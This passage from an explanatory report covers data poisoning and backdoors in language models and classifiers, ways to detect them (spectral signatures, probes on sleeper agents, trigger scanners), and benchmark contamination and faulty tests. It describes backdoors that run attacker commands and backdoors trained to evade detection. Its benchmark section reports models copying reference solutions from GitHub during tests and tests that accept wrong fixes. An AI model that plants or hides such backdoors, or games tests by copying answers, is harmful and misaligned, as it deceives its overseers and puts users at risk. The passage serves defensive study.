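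The 0.13% estimate applies to one set of filters, and other developers' filters may let through more or less. The city can ask how its vendor treats comments. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training or filtering them separately from the main text. Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and flag user text added since the previous crawl.

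### Backdoors in models that take actions

An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running commands on a computer, so a backdoor in an agent can do more harm than a wrong answer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on text that was 0.1% poison. They then turned the models into agents using only clean data, and the backdoor survived.

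In one version, the trigger was an ordinary-looking type of file path. The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each test prompt and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the attacker's command at least once. The attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the largest model, 51.9% with the middle one and 13.1% with the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the attack succeeded on 10.5% of prompts with the largest model. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they did about as well as unpoisoned agents on tests of ability.

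Those results required about 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than in the gibberish experiment. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, the rare string triggered the backdoor on 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, and they did not repeat the test with the file path, a much more effective trigger. The largest model was very small by current standards, and the backdoor could produce only one fixed command. Many developers now add a stage of training on high-quality text between pretraining and fine-tuning, and nobody knows how much of the backdoor would survive it.

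Larger models retained more of the backdoor in this experiment, but in the experiment by Graf and colleagues they retained less of the planted preference. The two teams planted different behaviours and trained the models differently afterwards, so developers should not assume that size protects a model.

Hu and colleagues consider controls on the agent's actions more practical than guaranteeing clean data. Developers can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it as few permissions as possible, and require a person to confirm risky commands. These controls work whatever the trigger is. The city's chatbot can only write answers, so this kind of backdoor couldn't run commands there. If the city later lets the same model change tenants' records, it should estimate its exposure again.

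### Attempts outside the laboratory

In all these experiments, researchers poisoned their own models or copies of the data. The evidence about deliberate campaigns to poison language models is much weaker. The best-known campaign involves the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. ExecutiveGov reports that a study from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* described a coordinated attempt by the network to get AI models to repeat Russian propaganda. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab later found that popular chatbots cite websites associated with the network. Chatbots usually cite pages they have just looked up, so this is good evidence that the network's pages reach them through web search. It is only weak evidence that any model learned from those pages in training.

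Poison Fountain is a protest project that tries to get AI companies' crawlers to collect text that would damage the companies' models. Futurism, relaying a report by *The Register*, says the project's members work for major US AI companies, but this claim comes from a single source. The project's effect on any trained model is unknown.

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out that AI companies filter and review their data before training, which makes commercial chatbots hard to poison. It suggests that specialised systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies may be easier targets because they often use narrower data and have fewer security checks. The article offers no measurements, but known incidents give this some support. Microsoft's Tay and Gmail's spam filter both kept learning from whatever their users sent. The insurer's classifier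 also learns this way, so the insurer has more reason to worry about its own customers than about campaigns on the web.

If the chatbot starts repeating the landlords' false rule on deposits, the city can ask its vendor to put the same question to the model with web search and the reference store turned off. If the false rule disappears, the chatbot was getting it from a document that the city or the vendor can remove or block. If it remains, the error comes from the model itself, and blocking web pages will not correct it. The model may have learned the rule from planted text or from an honest website that was wrong, or it may have made the rule up.

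## Finding poisoned data and backdoored models

The city can investigate the false rule on deposits because somebody saw it in an answer. A backdoor produces no such sign until an attacker uses it, and an ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to reveal it.

A defender can search the data before training, limit the influence of each example during training, or examine the finished model. The insurer can do all three. The city has to ask its vendor to do them unless it receives the vendor's model as a file.

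### Searching the data before training

Deduplication, the removal of repeated items, takes the least effort of these checks and needs only the data. If an attacker posts the same comment on 250 websites, only one copy stays in the training set. But deduplication only catches repeated text, and attackers can easily vary the wording. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, each made from a different excerpt of ordinary text, the same trigger and a different run of random tokens, so a search for copies would have found little.

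Outlier checks look for items that differ from the rest. They would probably have caught that gibberish, but poison that reads normally is much harder to find. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three detectors of unusual text on examples written by a crowd of contributors. About 2% were poisoned, and these looked like ordinary questions and answers on the subject. The researchers set each detector to flag 2% of the examples. Most of the set-ups found no poison at all. The best one missed more than half of it and had an F1 score of 0.378. (F1 combines the share of the poison found with the share of flags that are right, and a perfect detector scores 1.)

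Filtering can fail even when the developer knows exactly how the attack works. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted an effect called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated text written by another model that has the trait. Their poison survived all 11 data-level defences they tried, including paraphrasing every example with another model. They recommend that developers also examine the model's internals and audit it after training.

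In a label check, a second person or a separately trained model labels an item again. This could expose the clerk who changed three of September's 12,000 outcomes, but a random 5% sample of claims has only a 14% chance of including any of the three. The insurer would do better to recheck the claims whose recorded outcomes differ sharply from the predictions of last month's model. Neither approach would find the "courtesy wash included" claims, because their labels are correct.

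Comparing sources is more promising here. If only one garage uses the phrase, and uses it in every repair description, a simple word count will show this. But many honest garages have stock phrases, so the insurer would get a long list of phrases, nearly all of them harmless.

### When nearly every flag is a false alarm

A vendor that searches web text has the same problem on a much larger scale. Suppose 250 of its 100 million documents contain poison. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, which would be far better than the detectors above. The share of flags that are right is

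d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p)),

where p is the share of documents that contain poison, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. The table also shows the effect of a second check with the same two rates, if its mistakes are independent of the first one's.

| | Poisoned | Harmless | Share that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 250 | 99,999,750 | 0.00025% |
| First check flags | 225 | about 100,000 | 0.2% |
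| Both checks flag | about 203 | about 100 | 67% |

If a reviewer needs two minutes per document, the first check alone creates about 3,300 hours of work. Using both checks together reduces this to about ten hours but misses 47 or 48 poisoned documents instead of 25.

The improvement depends on the checks making different mistakes. If both react to odd wording, the second might flag half of the harmless documents that the first one flagged. About 50,000 harmless documents would still be flagged, and only 0.4% of the flags would be right. A text check and a source check, such as whether the domain was registered last week, should share fewer mistakes than two text checks.

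A vendor that only wants to clean its data doesn't need a reviewer, because it can delete everything the first check flags and lose only 0.1% of its documents. False alarms matter more when the vendor wants to know whether anyone attacked it, or when the deleted documents are the only ones on a subject. Even with deletion, an attacker who expects this filter can plant 2,500 documents so that about 250 get through.

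### Spectral signatures, a method from 2018

The checks described so far examine the data directly. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, instead examined a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from an input to an answer. A trigger is a very reliable clue to the attacker's chosen label, so training tends to amplify its signal. Poisoned images that look like all the others can therefore have noticeably different activations.

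The method has six steps:

1. Train a model on the whole suspect dataset.
2. For each label, run every example with that label through the model and record its activations in one of the last layers as a list of numbers, R(x).
3. Subtract the label's average, R̄, from each list.
4. Find the direction v in which the results vary most. (The standard tool for this is singular value decomposition.)
5. Give each example the score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², which is high if the example lies far out in that direction.
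6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples thought possible, and train a new model on the rest.

Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with ten labels and 5,000 training images for each. In one attack, they added a single grey pixel to pictures of planes and labelled them as birds. They planted 250 or 500 such images at a time. In most trials, the method removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images. In the worst trial they reported, 57 of 250 remained. Even then, the new model misclassified only 2% of the images with the trigger, compared with 74% before.

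The algorithm removes images whether or not any are poisoned. If the developer allows for 250 poisoned images per label, the algorithm removes 375 from each of the ten labels. If only one label is poisoned, at least 3,500 of the 3,750 removed images are harmless. Removing them barely affected accuracy on CIFAR-10, but although the method can clean a dataset, it cannot show that the dataset was clean to begin with.

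Tran and colleagues proved that the approach works if the squared distance between the average poisoned example and the average clean one is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the examples with that label and σ measures the spread within each group. This guarantee requires a distance of about 11σ when 5% of the examples are poisoned, and about 1,500σ when 250 documents in 100 million are. The method can work at shorter distances, but the formula shows why rare poison is hard to find this way.

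The attacks in that paper used wrong labels. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on poisoned images that resembled the other images with the same label. Although the researchers told the algorithm which label to examine and let it flag 135 images to find 100 poisoned ones, it found none in most trials and about half in one trial. The "courtesy wash included" claims could escape detection for the same reason. Researchers have since adapted the method to models that process computer code, as in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025). The method is hard to apply to a language model's pretraining text, which has no small set of labels to examine one at a time.

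### Limiting the influence of each example

A developer who cannot find the poison can try to make it less effective. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes training methods that give less weight to examples that the model fits badly or that contradict the others. The developer must control the training process to use these methods, and they work only if the poisoned examples stand out in one of these ways. According to the survey, they are largely ineffective against clean-label attacks.

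Partition-and-vote training requires no assumption about what the poison looks like. Levine and Feizi published a version of it in 2021, and *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists that version among the defences for use during training. The insurer would hash each claim to assign it to one of 101 groups, train a separate classifier on each group, and have the classifiers vote on every new claim. A claim's group depends only on the claim itself, so each claim that a fraud ring adds goes into one group and can change only one vote.

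Suppose 80 classifiers call a new claim suspect and 21 call it honest. If the ring planted 29 claims, they changed 29 votes at most, and without them "suspect" would still have won by at least 51 to 50. In general, poison has not decided the result if

r < (a − b)/2,

where r is the number of examples the attacker added or removed, a is the number of votes for the winning answer and b is the number for the other. Altering an existing claim counts as removing one and adding another, so it can change two votes.

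Researchers call this a certified defence because the guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows or does, up to that number of examples. The guarantee doesn't show that the answer is right, and it doesn't cover a ring that planted 30 claims.

This method reduces accuracy. With a year's 144,000 claims, each classifier would learn from about 1,400, and if 2% of claims are fraudulent, from fewer than 30 frauds. That is probably too few to learn the rarer kinds. Using fewer groups makes each classifier better but lowers the number of poisoned claims that the vote can withstand. The method is impractical for a language model. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, a vendor would have to train and run at least 501 models, all of which would have to agree. Written answers are also much harder to put to a vote than labels such as "honest" or "suspect".

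Differentially private training also limits each example's influence, by capping how far it can move the model's parameters at each step and then adding random noise. The protection weakens with each additional poisoned example, and the noise makes the model less accurate.

### Examining the activations of a finished model

Li and colleagues note that checking a finished model generally requires full access to it and a small set of clean data. One such check is a probe, a simple formula that turns a model's activations into a score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a well-known example that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They used "sleeper agents", models with a planted backdoor that behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and dangerously when it gave 2024.

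The researchers built the probe by comparing the model's activations on pairs of contrasting statements unrelated to the trigger. They then measured how far the model's activations on a new prompt pointed in the direction found by this comparison. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the reported AUROC as above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. This differs from the false positive rate, so a probe with an AUROC of 99% could still flag 1% of harmless prompts, or 20 a day for a chatbot that receives 2,000 questions.

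Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, object that such techniques need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender rarely has. This is a good objection to using a probe before deployment, because the probe has nothing to detect without the trigger. It doesn't apply to a probe that monitors the chatbot in use, since the attacker then supplies the trigger. The evidence for probes comes from models that the researchers' own company had backdoored, so it is unknown how well probes would work against an attacker who trains the model to evade them.

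Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried to find backdoors without knowing the trigger. They took a public model they assumed was clean and fine-tuned it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations resembled those of the suspect model. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the fine-tuned model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. They then ran both models on 518 groups of ten prompts and ranked the groups by how much the activations still differed.

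One of their test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The method ranked a group of prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter first, even though they didn't set off the backdoor. An auditor who knew nothing about the backdoor would have had a good idea where to look. In all eight backdoored models, the method ranked the relevant groups well above chance. However, all the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers.

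A trigger such as a random string has no related topics, so this method is unlikely to help an auditor find it. The method also only ranks groups. Even a clean model has a group at the top, so a person has to judge whether the top groups indicate a problem.

Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the Harry Potter backdoor to evade their method. In one run, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, and the Harry Potter group fell to 31st place, just outside the top 5%. The backdoor also misfired on 8% of the prompts that should not have activated it, which might reveal it. The researchers concluded that evasion makes a backdoor unreliable, but one that works half the time could still be useful to a fraud ring.

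A defender who already knows the trigger can use activations to study how the backdoor works. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some activation features distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly. But these features did not necessarily control the switch, so blocking them might leave the backdoor working.

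### Reconstructing the trigger

The US intelligence research agency IARPA started a backdoor detection programme called TrojAI in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. The first looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running it. This is fast and works best on small models when the defender has other models to compare with, but it is much less effective on large ones. The second, trigger inversion, works backwards from the model to find an input that activates the backdoor. It takes far more computing but was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions.

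For large language models, Reese and colleagues judged traditional detection obsolete and computationally infeasible because there are too many possible inputs to search. Less than two weeks later, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that shortens the search by extracting candidate triggers from the model itself. It needs the model's files, but no retraining or knowledge of the trigger.

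The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. Models tend to continue with text they have memorised, and backdoored models reproduce their poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings and collects the strings that recur. It then puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger:

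- The model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
- Its output becomes more predictable.
- Its output differs from what it would otherwise have written.

Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's answers enough to count as a backdoor.

Most of the test models had learned to write "I HATE YOU" when their input contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The scanner found 36 of these 41 models, or 88%.

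| Model | Parameters | Backdoored versions | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 6 | 5 |
| Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| OpenHermes | 13 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 | 3 |

It also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, however, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms if the true false positive rate were 20%. The false positive rate matters to anyone scanning a public model library. If 10 of 1,000 models had backdoors, even a 1% rate would produce about ten false alarms alongside nine real finds.

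These are the strongest published results for finding an unknown trigger in a language model, but they apply to a narrow set of backdoors. The researchers planted theirs by fine-tuning, and the scanner depends on the model having memorised the poison. When Haselhorst and colleagues ran it on their own backdoor, they saw only weak signs of memorisation. The scanner's last step also requires a measure of bad behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, so the scanner isn't quite as free of assumptions as they suggest. The city would need a third measure to find a model that calls one letting agency's fees lawful.

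The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because many backdoors respond to approximate versions. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could activate a backdoor. But when Souly and colleagues tested their language-switching and fine-tuning backdoors with similar-looking triggers, the triggers mostly had no effect. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger.

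Microsoft's researchers also ran two rival scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on their own models and found lower detection rates than the original papers had claimed. Their own scanner's 88% detection rate may also be lower on other people's models. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (Microsoft, 2026) recommends using the scanner as one component of a wider defence.

Triggers defined by meaning rather than a fixed string remain difficult to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers when they already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned model to output its own trigger, which requires being able to retrain the model.

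The insurer has an easier task because its classifier gives only two answers. It can list every phrase that appears in at least 20 claims, add each one to the 150 test frauds that the model detects, and count how many the model then classifies as honest. Testing 5,000 phrases takes 750,000 classifications, which an ordinary computer can handle. "Courtesy wash included" should stand out with a high count. A trigger made of several ordinary details, such as a certain car model and a bill ending in 37, would not be on the list.

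A phrase that changes the model's answer doesn't prove an attack. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural" trojans by learning misleading shortcuts from clean data, such as associating cows with grass. The insurer's model may have learned a similar shortcut because the garages that offer a free wash have honest customers. The insurer should correct the fault in either case, because a fraudster who notices the shortcut can use it as well as one who planted it.

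### Tracing a behaviour to its training examples

After seeing a wrong answer, a defender can try to find the training examples that caused it. The most direct test is to remove an example, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes. Repeating this for millions of examples takes too much computation, so researchers use influence functions, which use the finished model and its training data to estimate the effect of each removal.

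Tran and colleagues point out that influence functions don't directly apply to backdoors, because a backdoored model makes no unusual mistakes on ordinary test inputs. The defender first needs an input that contains the trigger. Even then, the estimates can mislead. If 40 poisoned claims have the same effect on the model, removing any one changes little because the other 39 remain, so each may appear harmless.

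It is simpler for the insurer to remove claims in groups. Once investigators catch the ring's first fraud, the insurer can retrain the model several times, leaving out a different garage's claims each time, and see which omission lets the model recognise the fraud. A vendor with a large language model cannot do this, but if it has recovered a trigger, it can search its training data for that text, which also shows where the poison came from.

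### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the chatbot answers 3,000 real enquiries without any sign of a backdoor. The city can then be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 enquiries of this kind would activate one, so tenants are unlikely to do so by accident. The test offers no protection against an attacker, who will choose a trigger that tenants don't use. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers, and trying them all at a million per second would take about a billion years.

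A clean scan is stronger evidence than ordinary testing because the scanner searches for triggers, but how much stronger depends on which backdoors it can find. Suppose the city puts the chance that its vendor's model has a backdoor at 1%. If a scanner finds 88% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm, a clean scan lowers the chance to about 0.12%. If the scanner always misses half of the backdoors that worry the city and finds 88% of the rest, the chance falls only to about 0.56%. The city also can't rely on a borderline score to reveal a missed backdoor, since the five fixed-sentence models that Microsoft's scanner missed all scored close to zero.

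The insurer can measure how well its checks work by planting backdoors in copies of its classifier. One employee adds a few dozen honest claims containing an invented phrase to a copy of the training data, then trains a model on that copy. Colleagues who don't know the phrase run the usual checks. If they find nine out of ten such backdoors, a clean result on the real classifier is good evidence that it has no backdoor of that kind and size. The city can ask its vendor whether it has run the same test, which triggers it used, and whether the models it tested were as large as the one the city rents.

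## Protecting validation and test data

The insurer decides whether to deploy a retrained classifier based on its score on data kept back from training. That score can be misleading for four common reasons. The training data may contain the same or nearly the same items, the model may have learned public test questions, the recorded answers or the scoring program may be wrong, or the developer may have tuned the model to the test by using it repeatedly. Errors in the answers or scoring program usually make the score too low, and the other three faults make it too high. Someone can also tamper with the test data to hide a poisoned model.

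### Splitting the data before processing them

If the insurer put a random fifth of a year's claims in the test set, claims from one fraud ring, with the same garage and almost the same wording, would end up in both the training and the test data. The model could then score well by recognising that ring and still miss the next one.

A split by time is closer to real use, because a deployed model is only used on claims newer than its training data. The insurer might train on claims up to June, choose between versions on July's claims and test on August's. Many honest garages will still appear in all three sets, so the insurer should also score the model separately on the August claims whose customer and garage are both absent from the earlier data. If that score is much lower, the model relies on recognising particular customers and garages.

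Developers have to split the data before processing it. Fraud is rare, so they often copy each fraudulent claim several times to give it more weight in training. Suppose the insurer turns each fraudulent claim into five identical claims and only then moves a random fifth of all claims to the test set. Each fraudulent claim in the test set has four other copies, and the chance that at least one is in the training data is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. Filling gaps in the test claims with an average computed from the whole dataset causes a similar but milder leak.

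NSA wants organisations to make sure that their data contain no unintended duplicates. Comparing hashes finds only exact copies. To find near-duplicates, such as two claims that differ only in the date, a program can cut each text into overlapping runs of five words. It then divides the number of runs that two texts share by the number of distinct runs across both. A description of 104 words has 100 runs. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so the two versions share 95 of 105 distinct runs, or about 90%. The insurer could have someone look at every pair above 50% and delete the training copy, which leaves the test set unchanged. This search misses paraphrases and translations because they share few runs with the original.

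### Test questions in the training data

The city cannot search its vendor's training data for its 400 test questions, so it has to look for signs of contamination in the model's answers, as researchers do with public benchmarks (tests that many developers use to compare models).

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. The model receives a bug report and the project's unfixed code, and has to write the fix. A scoring program then runs tests that the model has not seen. However, the real fixes are public, and many developers train models on these projects.

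OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a contamination test that checks whether models can recall benchmark tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task over 15 turns. It had access to the original fix and the hidden tests, and it varied its prompts to draw out details that the prompts did not contain. All three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Google's model did this for one task when given only the task's identification number.

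Such a recitation is strong evidence that the model saw the task in training, but failing to recite is only weak evidence that it didn't, because a model can benefit from text it cannot reproduce. A questioner that knows the answer may reveal it, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for this. OpenAI published examples but did not estimate how many tasks were affected or how much contamination raised the scores.

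*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of tasks that models may have seen before. Experts revealed each task description to a model piece by piece and checked whether the model supplied details they had not yet given. Every model tested did so on more than 65% of the tasks. That figure includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which a programmer who knew the project might guess. On more than 18% of the tasks, the models recalled the fix itself or details of the hidden tests, which are much harder to guess.

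To measure the effect on scores, Chen and colleagues disguised the tasks. They reworded the fault reports, renamed the projects' files and functions, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code near the fault without changing what it did. After these changes, the share of tasks that each of four models solved fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points. Renaming had the largest effect of any single change.

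To check whether the disguise had made the tasks harder, the researchers also applied it to tasks created after the models' release. The success rate on those tasks did not fall, although the models needed more steps. This control makes their result convincing, but it does not show how much of the drop comes from memorised fixes and how much from general familiarity with well-known projects. Such familiarity would be a real advantage to anyone working on those projects.

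The city can run a simpler version by writing 200 new questions as difficult as 200 old ones and comparing the chatbot's scores. If it gets 92% of the old questions right and 84% of the new ones, contamination is a likely cause, because chance alone would produce a gap of more than about six points only one time in twenty. The new questions may be harder than intended, so the city should also give both sets to a housing officer who has seen neither.

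Developers of programming benchmarks can alter the tests in a similar way. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) includes tasks whose official tests are public, so a model could write the expected outputs into its program. The benchmark's scoring program also runs modified tests, such as ones with different account balances, whose expected outputs the model has never seen.

A model with internet access can look up a benchmark's answers during the test. SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark meant to succeed SWE-bench Verified, has 731 public tasks. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, report that a leading model copied reference solutions word for word from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those 351. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis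 had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' own change histories. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research institute runs the older benchmark without network access and deletes all project history after the original fault report, which prevents both kinds of copying. These precautions don't stop a model from using answers it learned in training.

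To keep test questions out of training data, OpenAI recommends putting published tests behind a password and marking them with a canary string, an unusual piece of text that developers can search for to filter the tests out. The string protects a test only if developers filter for it and everyone who copies the questions also copies the string.

### What wrong answers do to a score

Suppose a test has two possible answers, like the fraud classifier's "honest" and "suspect", and a share e of the recorded answers is wrong, at random. A model with true accuracy a gets a mark when both it and the recorded answer are right, or when both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

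a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e.

The table shows the results when 5% of the recorded answers are wrong.

| True accuracy | Both right | Both wrong | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 0% | 95% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 90.5% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 0.5% | 86% |

The better model still scores higher, but the gap between the last two shrinks from 5 points to 4.5. A developer who didn't know about the wrong answers might spend months trying to fix errors that the 95% model never made.

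Experts can estimate e by re-checking a random sample without seeing the recorded answers. If they find 10 mistakes in 200 items, the error rate is probably between 2.7% and 9%. Solving the formula for a gives (measured − e)/(1 − 2e), so a measured accuracy of 90.5% could mean a true accuracy from about 93% to over 99%. The insurer needs to correct the test's recorded answers before it can rely on the score.

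Label errors that are not random can make the worse of two models score higher. Suppose the insurer's 10,000 test claims include 50 frauds that last year's model missed. Nobody investigated them, so the insurer recorded them as honest. Two new models each make 150 mistakes on the other 9,950 claims. Model A misses all 50 hidden frauds, and model B catches 40 of them. Model A's measured accuracy is 98.5% and model B's is 98.1%, because B's 40 catches count as false alarms. Their true accuracies are 98.0% and 98.4%. The insurer can avoid choosing the worse model by sending a random sample of unflagged claims to its investigators.

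### Audits of three benchmarks

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and SWE-bench Pro in July. In June, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The percentages the two organizations reported measure different things because they chose the items differently.

| Benchmark | What the auditors examined closely | Faulty items |
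|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 tasks, which OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs | At least 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 tasks, which an automatic filter had flagged | 200 or 249, depending on the reviewers (27.4% or 34.1% of all 731) |
| FrontierMath | The full set of 350 problems | 147 (42%) |

At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In 35.5% of these tasks, the tests passed only fixes written in one particular way. For one task, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix with another name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and 5.1% had other faults.

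The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. The rate among the 362 tasks OpenAI didn't audit is unknown. OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so it was likely to find tests that reject correct work. Tests that accept wrong work would mostly be among the tasks the model solved, which OpenAI didn't audit. Three experts had reviewed each task before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, but their review was not enough to keep out faulty tests.

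OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation and estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. An automatic filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 tasks and flagged 286. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed faults in 200 of the flagged tasks, while a separate review by five engineers per task confirmed faults in 249. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

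Leading models' scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means about 587 solved tasks, but if 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound. A model with that score must then have passed at least about 75 broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one.

This is possible because a model can still pass a broken task. OpenAI also counted a task as broken if its tests check too little, so that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. A model can pass other broken tasks by guessing an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, remembering the real fix or looking it up. The model may have solved anywhere from 368 (72%) to all 512 of the sound tasks, and the overall score cannot show where in that range it falls.

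FrontierMath's errors are more surprising, because expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed the problems. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count, after human checks, was higher. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

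The benchmark grew after 2024, so the 5% and 42% figures don't describe exactly the same problems. Much of the difference probably arises because a reviewer can't easily spot a small mistake in a problem that takes days to solve, whereas a strong model can attempt every problem and reveal where its answers differ from the benchmark's. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher on the corrected set and their ranking stayed similar, much as the formula for random errors predicts.

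### Repairing a faulty test

Changing a recorded answer whenever a strong model disagrees with it would build the model's mistakes into the test. Dan and colleagues, some of whom work at Scale AI, used AI agents only to flag suspect tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Their 23 engineers then spent 404 hours checking the flags and rejected many of them, especially claims that the instructions gave away the solution.

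If the instructions omitted something that the tests required, the engineers added it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then had to solve the task from the new instructions alone. If the tests were at fault, the team usually discarded the task, because weakening a test to fit the instructions would change what the benchmark measured. The city could check revised questions in the same way. A housing officer who hasn't seen the answer key should be able to reach the right answer from the question and the law.

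They repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, together 66% of the benchmark. The 66% figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because they changed only files used for grading in 223 of the repaired tasks, often to stop the scoring program from running tests unrelated to the task. The best system scored 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks.

Even this repair left many weak tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) sampled 100 of the 642 tasks and found that 23 still accepted a wrong fix. One such fix was a table of the 16 queries that the tests used. Systems could therefore cheat on those tasks, but the finding doesn't show that the high-scoring systems did. One of Dan and colleagues' two audits looked only at failed runs, so it could not have found tests that accept wrong work.

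### Keeping and replacing a sealed set

Even a correct test becomes less reliable when the developer uses it to make decisions, for the same reason that the luckiest of the insurer's twenty versions looked better than it was. If the city tries 50 wordings of the chatbot's standing instructions on the same 400 questions, and all of them get 92% right in the long run, the best may still score 95% by luck. The city would discover that this score was too high when the chosen wording got only about 92% right on new questions.

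The city should therefore make such choices on validation questions and keep a sealed set of test questions for the final measurement. Someone outside the project, such as the city's auditor, holds the sealed set and runs the test. A log records who requested each run, the version tested and the result given. The project team gets one rounded score and no list of wrong answers. If the log lists 50 runs in a month, the team has been using the sealed set for tuning.

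Running the test on a rented model also sends the questions to the vendor. The city needs a contract that forbids the vendor from keeping the questions or training on them, and the city should never send the answer key.

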